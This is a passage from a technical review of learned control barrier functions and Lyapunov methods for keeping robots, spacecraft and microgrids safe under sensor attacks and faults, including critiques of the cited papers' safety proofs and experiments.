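In the first test, a mobile robot had to stay on the road and at least 0.2 away from a pedestrian it was passing. It moved at constant speed and could only steer. Its sensors gave two readings of each position coordinate and one of its heading. The attacker could falsify the second reading of one coordinate. Training on 32,768 states took about ten minutes. In the CARLA driving simulator, the robot avoided the pedestrian and stayed on the road when it used the fault-tolerant barrier, but hit the pedestrian when it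 used an ordinary neural barrier trained without regard to attacks.

In the second test, a spacecraft approached a satellite and had to stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from it. The spacecraft's state consisted of three position coordinates and three velocities. One of two position readings had a random error that averaged −1 unit, a magnitude four times the minimum distance. The fault-tolerant controller kept the spacecraft within the required range, but the controller with an ordinary neural barrier did not.

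These results show that ignoring attacks can cause failures, but each comparison uses only two example trajectories. The controllers also differ in more than their barriers' training, since only the fault-tolerant one has several filters and the rule for discarding estimates. Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary neural barrier with those filters, so we can't tell how much the new training contributes. The spacecraft's error was a random bias, not an attack designed to cause a collision.

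### What the safety theorem requires

The theorem guarantees safety with a chosen probability if the training loss is exactly zero and the spacing between training states tends to zero. The spacing in the robot test was 0.125, more than 60 times the larger of the two estimation errors assumed in training. In the spacecraft test it was 1, with only 4,096 states for six dimensions. On average, about four of these lie inside the forbidden sphere around the satellite. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the falling losses that both barriers are valid, but they give no Lipschitz bound or formal verification for the states between the samples.

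The theorem also requires that the plant's state can be estimated after removing the sensors in any two subsets. Both tests had only two subsets, so the filter that ignores both always uses uncompromised sensors. In the robot test, the three remaining sensors measure both coordinates and the heading directly, so a controller could have ignored the two suspect readings from the start, with some loss of accuracy. The full method becomes necessary with three or more subsets, which neither test had. In the example with three receivers, ignoring every suspect sensor leaves no position reading.

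The probability claim has a separate problem. The theorem relies on an earlier result that the barrier condition keeps the system safe forever with probability 1 if the estimation error stays within its bound. This is false even with perfect measurements, as a simple plant shows. Let ẋ = u plus continuous random pushes, with x ≥ 0 as the safe set and h = x. The condition u ≥ −h allows u = −x. Near the boundary, this command shrinks to zero but the pushes stay as large as before, so x soon becomes negative. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2023 note by Clark, Fan and co-authors titled *Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold*.

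The estimator's error bound Δᵢ has a similar problem. For a linear plant with steady Gaussian noise, a Kalman filter's error will eventually exceed any fixed Δᵢ with probability one.

In 2025, Zhang, Li and Clark, in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks*, replaced the first claim with a bound for a limited time T. If h has largest value ζ, the bound for exact measurements is (h(x₀)/ζ)e^(−ζT). The exponent can't be right in general, because multiplying h by a constant changes it without changing the system or the barrier condition. With the condition's linear function α(h) = kh, a direct calculation gives

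(h(x₀)/ζ)e^(−kT).

This guarantee holds because e^(kt)h never falls on average until the system leaves the safe set, where h reaches zero, and because h never exceeds ζ. If k is 1 per second and h starts at ζ/2, the guaranteed probability of safety is 18 per cent after one second and 0.3 per cent after five. The real probability may be much higher, but the certificate doesn't prove that it is.

The 2025 paper uses sum-of-squares methods to check that the controller can satisfy the barrier conditions, and it does not train a neural barrier. It tests a wheeled robot under a sensor attack and a Boeing 747 model with actuator failures.

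### Other defences against false readings

Other work on sensor attacks mostly improves the estimator or the safety filter, not the way the barrier is learned. *Secure Safety Filter*, by Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), computes all the plausible states given the sensor outputs, then looks for a safe command close to the proposed one. The method allows for bounded measurement noise as well as attacks, and the experiments include a real drone. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) describes the plausible states exactly for discrete-time linear plants. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), the attacker may alter any sensor, and the controller can switch off selected sensors before it estimates the state. This method relies on a detector that compares the measurements with the output of an extended Kalman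 filter.

Tao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient Estimator-based Control Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems with Disturbances and Noise*, consider Gaussian noise in the plant and the sensors, together with an unknown disturbance to the plant. They use "resilient" to mean handling this noise and disturbance, not attacks. Their estimator predicts the next sensor output and attributes any mismatch to the disturbance. It then corrects the state estimate and passes the state and disturbance estimates to a safety filter. They tested the method on a quadrotor, in simulation and in real flight.

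This estimator offers no protection against a biased sensor. Suppose each state has one sensor, the predicted position is 2.0 and the position sensor reads 2.3. The formulas count the whole difference of 0.3 as a push on the plant, so the new estimate equals the sensor reading, 2.3. If the drone is at 2.0, the full sensor error reaches the safety filter. The filter's condition includes the plant noise but no margin for an error in the estimate. Tao and colleagues do not model a sensor attack.

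### Frequency control in a power grid

Electricity grids are an important application because a sudden change in load can make the frequency drop within seconds. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) used a neural Lyapunov function as a penalty while training a frequency controller. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural controller together with a quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx. The controller sets how much extra power a wind turbine draws from its spinning rotor when the frequency drops.

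The model is linear and has four states: the diesel generator's speed, its mechanical power, its valve position and the turbine's rotor speed, all measured as deviations from normal. An optimisation program computes good commands for many load changes, and the network learns to imitate them. The output of a tanh unit always lies between zero and its input, so the method guarantees stability by requiring V to fall for every output in that range. This reduces the decrease condition to a matrix inequality. Training alternates between improving the imitation and satisfying the inequality until the two agree.

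The test system was a simulated 33-node network with two diesel generators and three wind turbines. Without the new controller, the frequency fell to about 59.35 hertz after a power imbalance of 0.75 megawatts, below the limit of 59.5. With the controller on one turbine, it stayed at about 59.5.

The proof assumes exact measurements, because it sets u = π(x), where x is the true state. It also leaves out the load disturbance, so it proves that the linear model returns to normal after a deviation, but not that the frequency stays above the limit while an imbalance persists. In tests on the linear model, some trajectories fell slightly below the limit.

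The simulated network also differs from the one in the proof, which has no bias terms and so gives a command of exactly zero at the normal state. The simulated network gave small nonzero commands there, so Kamal and colleagues set small commands to zero before sending them to the turbine. This step caused a visible jump in the turbine's power, and the proof doesn't include the step.

If the matrix inequality holds strictly at every state, the Lyapunov argument for bounded reading errors gives a residual set around the normal state, but Kamal and colleagues don't calculate its size. The frequency limit is more fragile because the controller learns to use as little turbine power as possible, so the frequency often falls almost exactly to the limit. If a sensor understates the drop even slightly, the turbine may supply too little power.

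An attacker could create such an error gradually. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Network-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Resilient Microgrids Under Stealthy Drift Attacks*, study small, slowly changing perturbations that pass ordinary statistical checks and can eventually make a grid's voltage collapse. Their safety filter uses barrier functions based on the physics of the grid rather than learned ones. They prove that the tracking error stays bounded if the drift and the communication delays are bounded. This is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't require the drift to be random.
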